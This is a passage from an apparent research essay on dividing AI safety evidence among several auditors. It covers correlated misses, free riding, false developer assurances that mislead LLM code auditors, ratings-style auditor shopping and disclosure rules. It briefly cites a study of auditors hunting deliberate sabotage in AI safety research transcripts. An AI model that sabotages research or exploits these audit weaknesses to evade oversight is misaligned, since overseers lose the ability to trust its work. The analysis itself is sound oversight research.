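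The auditors could still get the right answer by adding up their raw counts, which gives the same result one auditor with all the queries would have got. Averaging their conclusions doesn't work, and the made-up numbers below illustrate how badly it can fail.

| | Flagged, group A | Flagged, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | −10 points |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | −10 points |
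| Counts added up | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | +22 points |

Both auditors would report that the model flags group B more often, even though over all 200 comments it flags group A nearly twice as often, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. So auditors with different parts of the evidence should exchange the evidence, or at least the counts, and not just their verdicts. This will be harder for most safety claims, because no simple tally can summarize transcripts or interviews.

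Pooling also lets a dishonest auditor distort the result. In a version of the experiment where auditors reported in rounds, one auditor with fabricated counts eventually made the unfair model look fair after about 80% of the rounds, while three such auditors needed about 10%. Biswas and colleagues propose a defence in which auditors give less weight to anyone whose new reports don't fit their earlier ones. With this defence, no clearly unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest.

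The method also limits how many queries each auditor can contribute per round. This matters when the evidence is split unevenly, because an auditor's weight in the pooled result depends on how many queries it made. If one auditor holds 80% of the evidence, the others can do little to outvote it.

An earlier study, *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024), did fix the total number of queries, dividing them evenly among auditors who each studied a different attribute, such as gender or race. In theory and on three datasets, the auditors generally got more accurate results when they shared the answers afterwards than when they worked alone. This makes sense because a loan application that one auditor submits to study gender also contains information about race. For example, if five auditors divide 1,000 queries, each sends 200 but can learn from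 all 1,000.

Planning the queries together beforehand worked less well, and accuracy sometimes fell as the number of auditors grew. A likely reason is that the plan divides the population by every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so many queries may go to groups with hardly anyone in them.

De Vos and colleagues didn't test uneven budgets, and their auditors all worked for one organisation with the same goal. Neither experiment involved transcripts, internal documents or a developer that chose what to hand over. A direct test wouldn't be very hard to set up. Researchers could plant a fault in a model, as in the game where teams searched for a hidden objective, and give different groups of auditors the same files divided evenly, unevenly, by document or by claim.

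### Leaks under different divisions

If each auditor independently has a 2% risk of leaking a secret, as before, a secret held by four auditors has about a 7.8% chance of leaking (1 − 0.98⁴). Giving each secret to only one auditor keeps its risk at 2%, whether or not the auditors receive equal shares.

Dividing the material among several auditors makes a leak more likely but usually smaller. One auditor with all the material has a 2% chance of leaking all of it. Four auditors with a quarter each have a 7.8% chance of at least one leak, but a leak will nearly always expose only one quarter. On average, 2% of the material leaks either way.

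If any leak would be a disaster, for instance because customers would leave when they read about it, the developer should use as few auditors as possible. If the pieces are dangerous only in combination, it should divide them among several auditors, since the chance that all four quarters leak is about one in six million.

Results that an auditor needs to see together, such as the tests of a safeguard and the details of how it works, may also be most useful to a thief in combination. Dividing results by claim gives both to the same auditor, so the developer may want to keep that set in a supervised reading room.

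The 2% figure is invented, and the real risk probably rises with the size of the auditor's share, because thieves have more reason to target an auditor known to have all the results.

### Economic theory on unequal information

*Asymmetric‐information allocation to avoid coordination failure* (Moriya and Yamashita, 2020) shows that it can be best for a manager to inform only some workers on a team, even if the workers are identical. An example in the working-paper version (Moriya and Yamashita, 2018) shows why.

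Two workers on a joint project each decide whether to work or shirk. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and the manager decides who learns which it is. The table gives one worker's payoff.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Only the other works | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Only this one works | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Neither works | 5 | 3 | 4 |

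If neither worker knows the conditions, both may shirk, because a worker who expects the other to shirk gets 4 on average by shirking and 3.5 by working. If both know the conditions, both may still shirk when conditions are bad, because a worker who expects the other to shirk then gets 3 by shirking and 1 by working.

Informing only one worker removes the trap. In good conditions, the informed worker does better by working, whatever the other does. The uninformed worker knows this and can expect their partner to work at least half the time. Even if the partner shirks in bad conditions, the uninformed worker gets an average of 5.5 from working and 5 from shirking, so they work. The informed worker can rely on this, and therefore does better by working in bad conditions too, getting 5 instead of 4.

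The manager pays a bonus if the project succeeds, and wants the smallest bonus that makes hard work by both the only possible outcome. Let π(1) be the amount that one worker's effort adds to the chance of success when the other shirks, and π(2) the amount it adds when the other works, with H for good conditions and L for bad ones. Informing one worker is then at least as cheap as informing nobody if

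[π_L(2) − π_L(1)] / [π_H(1) − π_L(1)] ≥ probability of good conditions

The top of the fraction measures how much the workers depend on each other, and the bottom measures how much the conditions matter. For example, if effort adds 10 and 30 percentage points in bad conditions and 40 and 50 in good ones, the fraction is 2/3. This is above one half, so informing one worker is best. The bonus must be at least 3.3 times the cost of effort if one worker knows the conditions, 4 times if neither does and 10 times if both do.

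This result depends on the workers needing each other. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) compare telling the whole team everything with making the best possible public announcement, when the manager also sets each worker's pay. If the workers can substitute for one another, full openness always gives the manager at least three quarters of the best achievable profit. If they need one another, full openness can leave the manager with no profit even when telling them nothing would have earned one. Dütting and colleagues consider only announcements that everyone hears, so their result doesn't show whether telling one worker more than another would be better.

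Auditors who look for the same fault can mostly replace one another. The second auditor adds *d*(*x₂*)(1 − *d*(*x₁*)) to the chance of finding it, which shrinks as the first auditor becomes more likely to find it. They depend on one another mainly when each holds one of two complementary test results.

A third line of work deals with very large groups. In *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* by Miyashita and Ui (2024), each agent responds to uncertain conditions and to what everybody else does on average. In one example, firms decide how much to produce without knowing demand. If all of them learn that demand is strong, they expand together and drive the price down, so someone who cares about their profits may want only some of them to know.

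Miyashita and Ui prove that no way of releasing the information beats targeted disclosure, which tells some of the agents everything and the rest nothing. But symmetric disclosure, which gives every agent an equally noisy private signal, can do exactly as well. (The noise differs from agent to agent, so this is not the same as sending everyone one document. A public announcement does strictly worse whenever it is best to inform only some agents.)

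Symmetric disclosure preserves more uncertainty than targeted disclosure if the recipients talk. Suppose targeted disclosure tells half of the firms everything and the rest nothing, while an equally effective symmetric scheme gives every firm a noisy signal. Before the firms talk, both schemes leave half of the uncertainty about demand on average. If demand is normally distributed and every firm then pools information with three others, about 6% remains under targeted disclosure and 20% under symmetric disclosure. An uninformed firm can learn everything from one informed contact, whereas each noisy signal adds only a little.

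Only some of the assumptions behind these results fit audits:

| Assumption | Does it hold for auditors? |
|---|---|
| The agents' efforts depend on one another | Mainly when complementary evidence is split between them |
| Pay depends on joint success | Not under a fixed fee |
| The person who releases the information wants everyone to work hard | Likely for a regulator, less certain for a developer |
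| Information changes how worthwhile effort is | Partly, but test results mainly change what an auditor is able to find |
| Everyone knows who is informed | Yes, if the developer shows the auditors the allocation |
| There are very many identical agents | No, there are a few specialists |
| Recipients can pass information on | Yes, unless contracts stop them |

The most serious mismatch between the theory and auditing is in the role of information. The workers in Moriya and Yamashita's example can do their jobs whether or not they know the conditions, and the manager uses information only to motivate them. An auditor without the transcripts can't check them, however motivated it is. The theory therefore gives a developer little reason to leave an auditor uninformed. The case for doing so is strongest when each auditor has only part of the evidence needed to check the same claim, and a developer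 can largely avoid that by dividing its material by claim.

The point about recipients who talk to each other applies better to auditors, because it doesn't depend on motivation. Random samples of transcripts, equal in size and different for each auditor, work much like equally noisy signals. Each conversation between auditors would reveal only part of the record, whereas a single conversation with an auditor who has the full record could undo a developer's effort to keep something from the others.

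## Giving several auditors the same results

If two auditors read the same transcripts, one can catch a fault that the other overlooks. But both may overlook the same faults, and each may be less careful because it expects the other to be thorough. A second auditor therefore helps most when the two make different mistakes and face consequences for carelessness.

### What a second look adds

Let *q* be the chance that an auditor misses a fault, and *ρ* the correlation between two auditors' misses, which is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

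P(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

Independent auditors would both miss *q*² of the faults, and the rest comes from their tendency to miss the same ones. If each auditor misses 40% of faults, a single auditor finds 60%, and two find more unless their errors are perfectly correlated:

| Correlation | Faults that at least one of two auditors finds | Gain over one auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 24 points |
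| 0.5 | 72% | 12 points |
| 1 | 60% | none |

The gain from a second auditor is (1 − *ρ*)*q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when each auditor finds half of the faults. If each finds 90%, or only 10%, the second adds at most 9 percentage points. A developer whose auditors find almost nothing should probably give them more information before hiring another.

The faults that one auditor misses are harder than average for a similar auditor to find, so a second auditor who makes different errors can be more useful than a more skilled one. Suppose two auditors each find 60% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second will find only 30% of the faults that the first missed, and both will miss 28% of all faults. If the second auditor's errors were independent of the first's, it could miss 70% of faults on its own and the share missed by both would still be 28%.

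Overlap also lets auditors estimate how many faults nobody has found, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose a system has 100 faults and two auditors with independent errors find 60 each. About 36 will be on both lists. Since the second auditor found 60% of the faults on the first auditor's list, it probably found about 60% of all faults, which correctly puts the total at 100.

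At a correlation of 0.5, the lists would have 48 faults in common, and the same reasoning would put the total at 75. The auditors have found 72 between them, so they would conclude that only 3 remain, when 28 actually do. Close agreement between auditors is therefore weak evidence that they have found everything, unless there is reason to think their errors are independent.

### Shared blind spots

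People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 programs that different people had independently written from the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everybody.

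Giving every auditor the same material adds another source of correlation between their misses. If a fault leaves no trace in the files the developer hands over, no auditor can find it there. Suppose this is true of 20% of faults, and each auditor independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each auditor then misses 40% of all faults, and two auditors both miss 25%, a correlation of 0.375.

The table compares this with a case where no fault is invisible, but faults range smoothly from obvious to nearly impossible to find. Both cases are invented, and their results match each other with one auditor and with two.

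| Number of auditors | All miss, if 20% of faults are invisible | All miss, if faults only vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 21% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 6% |

If no auditor can detect some of the faults from the shared results, auditors beyond the third or fourth are useless, and the developer should disclose new information instead of adding more auditors. If every fault can be detected but some are harder to find than others, even a tenth auditor helps. Data on pairs of auditors can't show which case applies, so a fair test would need at least three auditors reviewing the same material.

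The calculation in *Who Audits Whom*, where the benefit of a bigger panel levelled off after three or four auditors, makes an assumption similar to the one about invisible faults. The auditors are AI agents that share components with the AI agent they audit, such as the underlying model or the software that connects it to tools. The calculation assumes that each shared component has some chance of making all of them fail for the same reason, and that they otherwise miss faults independently.

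If each auditor misses 10% of faults, the share of faults that escape levels off at 9% when the auditors use the same model and tools as the agent they audit, 7% when they use another version of the model, and 4.6% when they use another vendor's model and tools. The share is 0.5% when models from several vendors work alongside a conventional program that checks results by fixed rules.

These results come from a formula, with assumed values for how much the auditors have in common. The paper's random simulations draw from the same formula, so they only confirm that the code works. The 4.6% figure is partly based on data from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together provided about as much information as two independent judges. But those judges were scoring text, not auditing, and 4.6% is an upper limit. According to the paper, a model in which faults vary only in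 difficulty fits the same data, and under that model nine auditors would miss less than 1%.

The comparison with two independent judges relies on a standard formula for the effective number of auditors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of auditors can't exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a large group is worth at most two independent auditors. The formula is right for averaging opinions but a poor guide when only one auditor needs to find the fault. The ten auditors in the table above have an effective number of 2.3. That many independent auditors would miss about 12% of faults, but the ten miss 20% in one case and 6% in the other.

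A human auditor shares no software with an AI system, which removes one source of correlation, but faults that are hard to find remain hard to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had people look for deliberate sabotage in research records. Pooled audits identified more of it than single audits did.

### Deference to the developer's conclusions

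A developer that shares its test results often shares its interpretation of them too. If that interpretation is wrong, it may mislead every auditor in the same way.

The closest evidence is about AI models that check code for security holes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with it repaired. The models also received notes from an analysis program, listing which safety checks protect each risky operation and which are missing.

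Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes. A false assurance described a vulnerable function as having the check it lacked. A false alarm described a repaired function as lacking a check it had. They compared both with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference came from whether the notes were true, not from their presence. The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

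True notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. False assurances hurt some models' performance. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances, and four of the seven models in a later replication lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they made two models more accurate. Apparently the models looked for the supposedly missing check, found it, and judged the function safe.

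The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, mostly because it didn't check the assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Part of the gap remained, since it refuted every false claim for 48 of the 57 repaired functions but for only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones. Not every model behaved like this, and one that flagged nearly everything as vulnerable was unaffected by either kind of false note.

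Safety reports contain many assurances, for example that the testers tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability or that they tested the version customers use. If such assurances raised two auditors' miss rates from 25% to 36%, the increase seen in the DeepSeek model, the chance that both miss a fault would roughly double, from 6% to 13%, even if their errors were independent. The real effect could be larger, because the same assurance would steer both auditors away from the same place and make their errors more correlated.

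Safety reports are very different from C functions, though, so these results may not apply to them. Human auditors know that the developer has an interest in the outcome, so they may accept its claims less readily than an AI model accepts a tool's output. But Liu and Gao cite decades of research in which people relied too much on automated aids. The false notes in Liu and Gao's study were also fairly easy to expose, because the model had the code that contradicted them. An auditor may not have the records that would contradict a developer's false claim.

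Withholding the conclusions may not solve the problem. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, the DeepSeek model did no better where the assurances had been false, and the share of vulnerabilities it caught fell by 10 points where they had been true. Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes, then letting it reconsider, improved its results against false assurances by only about 5 points. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify produced a gain of 18 points at first but only about 8 on new functions, which was no longer statistically significant.

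The best approach was to check each claim separately and then show the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when it was given false assurances. A second model improved by 6 points, which may have been due to chance. In an earlier comparison, silently deleting the refuted claims helped half as much as listing them.

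This suggests that a developer with several auditors should give them the raw results first and the conclusions later, as a list of claims for someone to check. Checking the claims probably matters more than delaying the conclusions.

### Free riding in joint audits

The analysis so far assumes that the auditors' effort is fixed. In practice, an auditor may do less because it expects another auditor to find whatever it misses. Accountants have studied this problem in joint audits, where two firms audit the same company and sign a common report.

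Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, model how much precision audit firms choose to buy, meaning how exactly their evidence establishes the company's true accounts. Precision is expensive, but misstatements also cost the firms money through lawsuits and damaged reputations. In a joint audit, the firms share the cost of misstatements, so each gets only part of the benefit of its own work. Big firms produce precision more cheaply than small ones and bear a larger share of the cost of misstatements.

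Under these assumptions, two big firms together produce exactly as much precision as one big firm, for a lower fee. A big firm and a small one produce less precision than the big firm would alone. The second result counts against a rule the European Commission had been considering, which would have required large companies to hire at least one auditor from outside the four biggest firms.

To illustrate free riding, suppose the expected loss from misstatements is 100 divided by total precision, and each unit of precision costs 1. An auditor who bears the whole loss buys 10 units, because beyond that another unit costs more than it saves. If two auditors bear 70% and 30% of the loss, the one with the larger share buys about 8.4 units. The other buys nothing, because the next unit would cost it 1 and save it only 0.43.

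In this example, two auditors with equal shares do even worse and stop at 7.1, so it can't explain why two big firms match one. A different assumption about costs can explain it. Suppose precision gets more expensive as an auditor buys more of it, perhaps because the easy checks come first, and the price of the next unit is a tenth of the precision the auditor already has. The table gives the total precision under both assumptions, which are illustrations and not the equations of Deng and colleagues.

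| Who bears the loss | Every unit costs 1 | Cost rises with the auditor's workload |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor bears all of it | 10 | 10 |
| Two equally efficient auditors bear 50% each | 7.1 | 10 |
| Two equally efficient auditors bear 70% and 30% | 8.4 | 10 |
| The same shares, but the second auditor's costs are twice as high | 8.4 | 9.5 |

When each additional unit of work costs more than the last, each of two equal auditors cares about only half of the loss, but each also does only half of the work and avoids the most expensive part. These effects cancel out, so total precision is the same as with one auditor. The total cost of the work is half of what a single auditor would pay, consistent with the lower fee. If one auditor is less efficient, total precision drops because part of the responsibility has moved to an auditor whose work costs more.

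The two equal auditors still free ride, so together they are only as diligent as one auditor. If each cared about the whole loss, they would buy more, 12.6 units between them.

The earlier conclusion that even a mediocre second auditor is useful if its errors are independent assumed that the first auditor would keep working just as hard. If an experienced testing organisation and a small newcomer sign one report, the experienced one may cut its effort by more than the newcomer adds. The risk is smaller if they report separately.

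The evidence from real joint audits doesn't settle the matter. France has required joint audits of public companies since 1966, and Denmark required them from 1930 until 2005. By 2009, according to *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor. Most companies evidently didn't think a second auditor was worth the money, but a company isn't a neutral judge of how closely outsiders should examine it. Coordinating two audit firms also has a fixed cost, which the main model leaves out.

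Deng and colleagues describe the earlier empirical results on both audit quality and fees as mixed. For a later review, *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?* (2017), Velte found 21 suitable studies, most of them from Europe. Eleven dealt with audit quality and twelve with costs. These were too few for a proper meta-analysis, so Velte counted the significant results in each direction and ignored their size.

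Researchers can't observe the misstatements that auditors missed, so these studies mostly treat unusually large accruals as a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that doesn't correspond to cash. It is also hard to compare companies that have joint audits with companies that don't, because those that choose joint audits may differ from the rest, and almost no companies go without them where they are compulsory.

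Even a clear result would only partly apply to AI audits. Joint auditors usually divide at least some of the work, so a finding about joint audits may reflect that division more than the effect of a second review. Velte expects the second review to raise costs, but thinks two equal partners could save money by dividing the procedures efficiently.

### Whether a colleague protects or exposes an auditor

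Free riding doesn't always harm the people who do it. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies people who must decide whether to accept something, such as a product, based on information from an interested party. Each can pay to find out the truth first. If someone does, the others automatically learn the finding with some probability, which the paper varies.

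Sharing makes each person less likely to check, because they might learn the finding from a colleague instead. More sharing reduces what people know on average if each checks more than half of the time, and increases it otherwise.

In one example, two people each lose 0.5 on average if they decide without knowing the truth. Each person's cost of checking is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.625.

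| | No sharing | Certain sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each person checks | 80% | 44% |
| Chance that each person learns the truth | 80% | 69% |
| Average loss from bad decisions | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average spending on checks | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Total loss | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Auditors given the same results know less and make worse decisions, but they do so much less checking that they are better off overall. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that sharing improves welfare in this way whenever the public information stays the same, and that average knowledge can fall even when the interested party can change what it discloses.

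This offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on an AI audit, because the people in the model pay for their own checks and suffer from their own mistakes. When hired auditors save themselves work, most of the harm from the faults they miss falls on the public. For audits, the more relevant part of the result is that people know less.

A colleague's knowledge can also make an auditor work harder. In Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, an auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and an overseer may then check a clean report. The auditor loses *L* if the overseer discovers that the project was bad. The auditor's chance of catching a bad project, which stands for its effort, works out as

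effort = (*L* / 2*k*) × chance that the overseer exposes a wrong report

where *k* measures how expensive effort is. Gao and colleagues prove that effort rises as the overseer's own information improves, because a better-informed overseer concentrates its checks on projects that are actually bad.

For example, suppose *L*/*k* is 0.8 and the amount investors would lose is also 0.8 times the overseer's own cost parameter. If the overseer has no information of its own, it exposes 37% of wrong reports, and the auditor catches 15% of bad projects. With perfect information, these figures rise to 80% and 32%. An uninformed overseer can raise the share of bad projects the auditor catches from 15% to 19% by committing in advance to a fixed amount of checking.

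The overseer in this model can punish the auditor, but a second auditor normally can't. The result therefore applies to parallel auditors only if one suffers when the other finds something it missed. In a joint audit, an auditor instead benefits from its partner's discovery, which saves both from embarrassment.

An auditor's expected loss from missing a fault could depend heavily on whether auditors report jointly or separately. Suppose that an auditor loses 100 in reputation when somebody shows that it missed a fault, and that only a fifth of the faults missed by every auditor come to light. A lone auditor then loses 20 on average for each fault it misses. Now suppose a colleague finds 60% of faults, with independent errors. If they sign a joint report, the auditor loses only when the colleague also misses the fault and it later surfaces, so the average loss falls to 8. If they report separately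 and somebody compares the reports, the average loss rises to 68.

The figures are invented, but the assumption that most missed faults stay hidden seems realistic, and it makes a second auditor a strong threat. Correlated errors weaken the threat. At a correlation of 0.5, the colleague would find only 30% of what the auditor misses, and the average loss would be 44. Auditors who fear exposure may also report every oddity, which would increase false alarms.

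### Separate reports before exchange

Auditors with the same material should write their first reports separately. Otherwise nobody can tell who found what, and conversation may make their errors more similar. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) provides some evidence of this for AI reviewers. Panels that saw shared messages could seem robust while wrongly flagging harmless content. The experiment used single simulated messages instead of real discussions, and the effect differed between models, so it shows only a possible risk when human auditors talk.

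Separate reports alone don't prevent free riding. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, people decide whether to check without knowing what the others have done, but they put in less effort because they expect to hear the findings afterwards. An auditor who knows that an exchange is coming may also write a thin first report and wait for the others' findings. Somebody has to keep the first reports and compare them, so that submitting a thin one is embarrassing for the auditor.

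The exchange is still worth having, because the alternative is a mechanical rule for disagreements. Say that each auditor catches 60% of faults and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no fault, with a correlation of 0.5 in both kinds of error. The outcome then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 60% | 5% |
| An alarm from either auditor is enough | 72% | 7.4% |
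| Both auditors must agree | 48% | 2.6% |
| The auditors re-examine disagreements and get 90% of them right | 70% | 3.1% |

Re-examination catches nearly as many faults as the most sensitive rule, with less than half the false alarms. The 90% figure is optimistic if the more senior auditor simply wins the argument. As when the material is divided, auditors should exchange evidence as well as verdicts, and state which claims that evidence contradicts. Liu and Gao's models did better when they saw the refuted claims, and people might too.

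Exchanging findings can't correct an error that both auditors made, because if both missed a fault, they have no disagreement to re-examine. The exchange may still help if one of them noticed something odd but left it out of the report, so first reports should include weak suspicions.

### Uncertain overlap and named responsibility

A developer doesn't have to duplicate everything to discourage free riding. It may be enough that auditors can't tell which material somebody else is also reading.

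*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a manager whose workers investigate different but related questions. Workers with similar questions can judge each other's answers, so the manager can save money on incentives by keeping the questions close together, but spreading the questions out produces more knowledge. Secret random assignment largely avoids this conflict. The manager usually spreads the workers out, but occasionally gives some of them nearly identical questions and promises a large bonus in those cases. Each worker knows only their own question and can't rule out that a colleague has a similar one.

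As the overlaps become rarer and the bonuses larger, the manager gets close to the best possible spread at the lowest possible cost. This assumes workers care only about their average pay. Real auditors would probably dislike depending on a large but unlikely bonus, so a practical version would need more frequent overlaps and smaller bonuses.

For example, a developer could divide its transcripts among auditors and give each transcript a 10% chance of also going to a second auditor. This would increase the number of disclosures by 10%, whereas giving every transcript to two auditors would double it. An auditor who skimmed 20 transcripts would have an 88% chance that another auditor was reading at least one of them. Since most transcripts contain no fault, comparing the auditors' findings would reveal little about who had been careless. To detect carelessness, the auditors would have to write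 a short judgement on every transcript, or somebody would have to plant a few faults in the transcripts.

The threat of comparison also depends on the other auditor doing the work. An auditor that suspects its colleague is skimming too has little to fear. Ichihashi and colleagues solve this by starting with the worker whose answers the manager can check directly, then using that worker to check the next one, and so on. The organiser of an audit could similarly start with an auditor whose work it can test against planted faults.

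In a small field where auditors know each other, it may be hard to keep secret which transcripts go to more than one auditor. The organiser can announce what fraction do, since auditors only need to be unaware of which ones. The developer shouldn't choose the shared transcripts, because it could give the embarrassing ones to only one auditor.

Named responsibility is simpler and needs no secrecy or lottery. Each safety claim gets a lead auditor, who signs the conclusion and takes the blame if it is wrong. In the toy example with a constant cost of 1 per unit, this raises precision from 7.1 or 8.4 back to 10, because one auditor again bears the whole loss. However, it does not reduce correlated errors, and the other auditors may stop paying attention.

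Assigning two auditors to one claim is better only if each remains fully liable for what it misses. In the version with rising costs, two auditors reach 12.6 if each bears the whole loss and 10 if they split it. A contract that makes them jointly responsible and divides the blame between them loses this advantage.

A developer could also make one lead auditor responsible for each claim without letting the lead know which material will be checked twice. It would send an unannounced sample of the lead's material to a second auditor, preferably one with a different background and different tools. The second auditor would write a report before seeing the lead's. For the few claims where a missed fault would be catastrophic, a sample is probably not enough, and a second auditor should read everything.

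## How disclosure rules change what the developer tests and reveals

A developer that knows what its auditors will see can choose which results go to whom, skip tests that might turn out badly, and spend its safety budget on the areas auditors examine. A disclosure rule that would work well if the developer's behavior stayed the same may therefore work badly once the developer responds to it.

### Choosing the evidence and the auditor

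A developer can disclose selectively and still truthfully claim that it withheld nothing. If it knows which results form complementary evidence, it can split each pair between two auditors while giving them equal shares.

The developer can also choose a lenient auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits across US industries and found clear precedents for auditors being compromised because the audited company selects or pays them, and for nondisclosure agreements keeping findings private. An auditor with other sources of income is harder to pressure. Buck writes that Redwood would be sorry to lose its official relationships with AI developers but could easily survive without them, which probably isn't true of a firm that only does audits.

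A developer can benefit from shopping for an auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor misses 40% of faults, independently of the others. If the developer quietly hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, a faulty model gets a clean report 78% of the time, compared with 40% with a single auditor.

If the chance of a fault was 20% beforehand, a reader who believes there was only one audit will think the clean report has lowered it to about 10%. The true figure is 16%. If the developer had to publish all three reports and all were clean, it would be under 2%. (Correlated errors make both shopping and honest repetition less effective.)

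### A rule against shopping for credit ratings

The closest precedent is in finance, where a company that issues bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to grade their risk. In ratings shopping, the issuer asks several agencies what grade they would give and hires the one that offers the best. Secrecy makes this easier. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) cites earlier research which found that agencies' contracts guarantee a firm's right to keep its rating secret.

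According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, worries about shopping and about issuers paying for their own ratings led the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to amend its Rule 17g-5 in 2009. The amendment covers structured products, which are securities backed by a pool of assets such as mortgages. An outside agency can't easily rate these without data that only the issuer has. The rule, which applied from June 2010, works as follows:

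- The issuer, or the bank that arranges the deal, promises the hired agency in writing to post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, at the same time.
- The hired agency keeps a website of its own, listing every such product it is currently rating for the first time and where to find the issuer's material.
- Any other registered agency gets free access once it has certified to the SEC that it will use the material only to determine or monitor ratings.

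An agency that uses the websites often must also rate at least 10% of the products whose material it opens, according to DFIN (2023), a vendor of compliance services. Cadwalader warned clients in *Recent Changes to SEC Rating Agency Reform Impose Burdensome Requirements* that they must also post what they tell the agency orally.

The rule is supposed to work mainly by deterrence. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* explains that an issuer will find it harder to extract an inflated rating if a second agency may publish a lower, unsolicited one.

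Other rating agencies seem to have made little use of their access. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) summarises a letter in which two industry groups called the rule ineffective because "very few" outside agencies had requested access. The groups based this on discussions among member firms that issue the rated products. These firms bear most of the rule's cost, so they aren't neutral, but they would know who had requested access. The SEC didn't dispute the claim and told its staff to evaluate the rule further.

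*Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2013) quoted an executive at the rating agency Fitch who took a more favourable view, saying that agencies now all got the same information. This benefits agencies that are hired together, but it doesn't show that agencies that weren't hired issued ratings. It is also unclear whether ratings became more accurate. More than a decade after the rule took effect, the SEC wrote only that the rule "may promote" the integrity of ratings.

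The threat could have worked despite low use, since an issuer might behave better merely because somebody could check. But a threat that is rarely carried out will probably stop influencing issuers. Issuers didn't pay outside agencies, so those agencies had little reason to carry it out. Their opinions may also carry less weight. At the end of 2018, the three largest agencies accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings, and the SEC noted that the guidelines of pension plans and investment funds often name the agencies whose ratings they accept.

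A similar rule for AI would let every qualified auditor see any material the developer showed to one of them. Posting the material would cost little compared with reviewing it. The SEC estimates that its rule costs about $14 million a year for some 1,480 new deals and 9,250 older ones, whereas a single AI audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The rule would probably make little difference unless somebody paid the second auditor.

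The rule also equalises access without increasing it, since an issuer can still comply if it tells its hired agency less and everyone else less too. If a developer under such a rule had to write down every remark for the other auditors, it might become more guarded with its main auditor, especially in conversation.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A developer can't disclose the result of a test it never ran. Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 60 if it isn't, with equal odds. Untested, it sells for 80. If the developer must disclose every result, a tested product sells for 100 half the time and 60 the other half, which also averages 80. The test adds nothing to expected revenue, so a developer that cares only about revenue won't pay for it.

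Now suppose the developer may stay silent, and buyers treat silence as bad news and pay 60. The developer gets 60 if it doesn't test. If it does, it gets 100 after a good result and 60 after a bad one, for an average of 80. It will therefore test if the test costs less than the expected gain of 20.

In Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, buyers are less suspicious, because they know that some silent firms have nothing to hide. If *q* is the chance that a silent firm never tested, then

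expected harm given silence = *q* × (average harm) + (1 − *q*) × (average harm among firms that hide a result)

In the example, if products without a disclosed test result sell for *s*, a test raises a firm's expected price by (100 − *s*)/2. When hardly any firm tests, a missing result rarely means a bad one, so *s* is close to 80 and a test adds 10. When half of firms test, *s* is about 73 and a test adds 13. So the more firms test, the more pressure the others face to test.

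In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can keep silent about bad results because a firm with a bad result can pass for one that didn't test. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that silence should not last if every firm knows its own quality. The best of the silent firms would disclose to avoid being judged by the group's average, then the next best would do the same, and so on. An AI developer that is known to test every model would find it harder to pass for one that hadn't tested.

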